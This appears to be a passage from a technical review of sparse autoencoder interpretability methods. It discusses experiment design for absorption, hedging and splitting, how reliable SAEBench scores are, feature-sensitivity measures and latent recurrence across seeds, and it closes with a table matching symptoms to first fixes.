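The new sparsity mechanism has to weaken the incentive being tested. L1 and BatchTopK both reward absorption, so switching between them could leave absorption unchanged even if sparsity pressure causes it. The batch-wide penalty of Jin and colleagues is more suitable because it penalizes absorption more without changing the reconstruction term. A limit on groups of latents would do the same for splitting. For hedging, varying the width is more useful than varying the sparsity mechanism, because a better distance should matter most when there are too few latents for the features.

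Jin and colleagues have already run the squared-error half of this design for absorption. If sparsity pressure causes absorption, their penalty should reduce it by about as much under another distance as it did under squared error. The earlier tests of the unsquared distance on BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs nearly completed the design, but they did not isolate the sparsity mechanism, because a Matryoshka SAE also changes the reconstruction term.

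Each of the four SAEs needs several seeds. If the scores vary between seeds as much as BatchTopK's did in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, five seeds per SAE would give a margin of error of roughly 0.02 for the average effect of changing the distance. The margin for the difference in that effect between sparsity mechanisms would be twice as large. Halving either margin would require four times as many seeds.

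### Which benchmark scores to trust

Many of the results in earlier sections come from SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of its tests in three ways. The simplest was to run each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, two single scores must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

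| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Written descriptions of latents | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

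These thresholds cover only the noise from repeating the test, and retraining the SAE adds more. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants differing only in their number of nested levels, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL's combined score and the one-latent and five-latent scores from the 113-dataset version of sparse probing. On several tests, including the original one-latent sparse probing, the best-scoring variant was different for each seed.

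The audit also checked whether scores improve during training and whether they agree with true quality on SynthSAEBench. Targeted probe perturbation and the spurious-correlation test failed both checks. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell during training. At the usual setting of 10 latents, targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true features, and an artificial SAE with perfect features scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on the spurious-correlation test. Chanin recommends against using either test.

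This may explain why the two tests disagreed about the best weights for balanced Matryoshka SAEs. It also weakens the case for whitening, since two of the clearest gains for whitened ReLU SAEs were on these tests. BeFOND's 0.015 lead on one-latent sparse probing is below the 0.035 threshold for the original version of that test, so it could be noise if each score came from a single run.

Sparse probing agreed best with the true features, but it stops distinguishing SAEs once they are fairly good. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy on nearly every trained SAE, while the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also doesn't penalize latents that fire too often, because the probe can learn its own threshold. In the synthetic SAEs, latents continued to match the true directions well as L0 rose, but how accurately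 they fired usually peaked and then declined.

Chanin did not audit the absorption score, because it is meant to detect a specific failure, not to measure general quality. Its reliability is therefore uncertain, although several independent experiments have found the large differences between Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs.

### Does a latent fire when it should?

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) proposed a measure of missed cases that needs no labelled concepts and would complement the absorption score. They collect 15 short texts that activate a latent, ask a language model to write 10 similar texts, and record the fraction that also activate the latent. The method doesn't require a description of the latent, so a poor description cannot lower the score.

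One test used latents from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents whose written descriptions worked well, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were fair tests, human judges compared some that had failed to activate a latent with texts that did activate it. The judges rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the activating texts, compared with 83% of other texts that did activate the latent.

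Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as width increased in all seven SAEBench designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption could explain part of this drop, but the measure can't confirm it because it doesn't track whether another latent took over the direction of one that failed to fire.

Sensitivity also misses some failures. Suppose a latent for words starting with S fails to fire on 5% of them. If it is tested on 10 new texts, it has a 60% chance of a perfect score, so the measure is better for comparing whole SAEs than for confirming that one latent is reliable. A latent that fires on everything would also score perfectly, which may partly explain why sensitivity rises with L0. Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that needed a longer context to fire. This removed about half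 the latents they sampled from the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAEs and 79% from the million-latent ones, so the measure provides little information about rare features.

### Do the same latents appear again?

Two SAEs can have similar benchmark scores and still contain different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. It matched latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

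For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder choose the same partner | Latents shared with the 500-million-token SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

SAEs trained on smaller token budgets already scored close to the 500-million-token SAE on reconstruction and sparse probing. Absorption did not improve steadily with more data and was often lower in SAEs trained on less. A researcher who looked only at these scores might stop training long before the latents stabilized.

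Different seeds may reduce the overlap further. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matching latents have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that both runs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of latents recurred between SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds.

A test of a new objective should measure the share of latents that recur across seeds after training with the full budget. A higher share makes individual latents more trustworthy to study, although hedged latents can recur too.

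### Limits of the first-letter test

Most absorption scores cover only one family of concepts, the first letters of words. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the scoring to weekdays, animals and other families, which is a useful step towards a broader test.

Family size can distort tests that use new concept families. Zhang and colleagues traced the failure of their first measure, described earlier, to this problem. The measure was the share of a family's words on which the same latent was the most active. This share is at least 25% in a family of four words and at least 10% in a family of ten, so small families score higher whatever the SAE has learned. To check their second measure, they repeated the analysis with words assigned to the wrong families. None of 500 such regroupings gave as strong a correlation as the real families. A broader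 absorption test could use the same controls.

The first-letter test also depends on a probe. If a small model represents a concept weakly, the probe's direction is unreliable, and so is any score based on it. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption and other tests with labelled concepts gave quite different results on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and they rely mainly on Gemma 2 2B, the larger model.

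SAEBench's default settings add another source of error by including contributions from every latent, other than the letter's own, that points even slightly towards the probe direction. Suppose a letter's own latents supply 3 units of the probe direction, which is less than the activation contains, and 60 unrelated latents supply 0.02 each. The absorption score for that token is $1.2/(1.2+3) \approx 0.29$, although no single latent has absorbed the letter. Negative contributions do not cancel the positive ones, so chance overlaps can only raise the score.

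A low score can be misleading too. In a vocabulary with 1,000 words starting with S, compare two latents:

| | Selective latent | Broad latent |
|---|---|---|
| S words on which it fires | 900 | 990 |
| Other words on which it fires | 20 | 1,000 |
| Largest possible absorption rate | 10% | 1% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The broad latent looks better on absorption because it misses fewer S words, but half of its activations are false positives. Chanin and colleagues saw the same trade-off in real SAEs as L0 rose.

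Absorption can also be low because an SAE has no latent for the letter. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found this in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50. The latents that best matched a letter fired on only 9–70% of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the missing cases. An absorption rate is therefore informative only alongside the latent's recall and precision.

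### From symptom to first change

When a general latent misses cases, we should first check which latents fire instead and whether their decoder directions contain the general concept. To tell hedging from absorption, we can add latents and see whether the general latent's decoder direction changes, which would suggest hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso did this to measure hedging degree.

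| Symptom | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| A general latent misses cases, and specific latents carry its direction there | Absorption, from sparsity pressure | Raise L0 if it is low, then try a Matryoshka SAE or a penalty on overlapping latents |
| A latent contains part of a correlated concept that has no latent | Hedging, from squared error and limited width | Widen the SAE |
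| Most latents overlap with unrelated activations, and raising L0 reduces this | Hedging, from squared error and too few active latents | Raise L0 |
| Many specific latents cover a concept, and no general one does | Splitting, mainly from sparsity pressure | Try a Matryoshka SAE or grouped latents, unless the finer distinctions are useful |
| A latent rarely misses a case but raises many false alarms | L0 too high for that latent | Lower L0, or try JumpReLU |
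| Variance explained is high, but the model predicts text badly from the reconstructions | Squared error gives too little weight to directions the model uses | Finetune briefly on KL divergence plus squared error |
| The most important latents differ between runs and fire together on tokens with massive activations | Latents that cancel along the dominant direction | Remove that direction before training |
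| Scores are stable, but few latents recur between runs | Too little training data, or several solutions that fit equally well | Train on more tokens, then compare several seeds |
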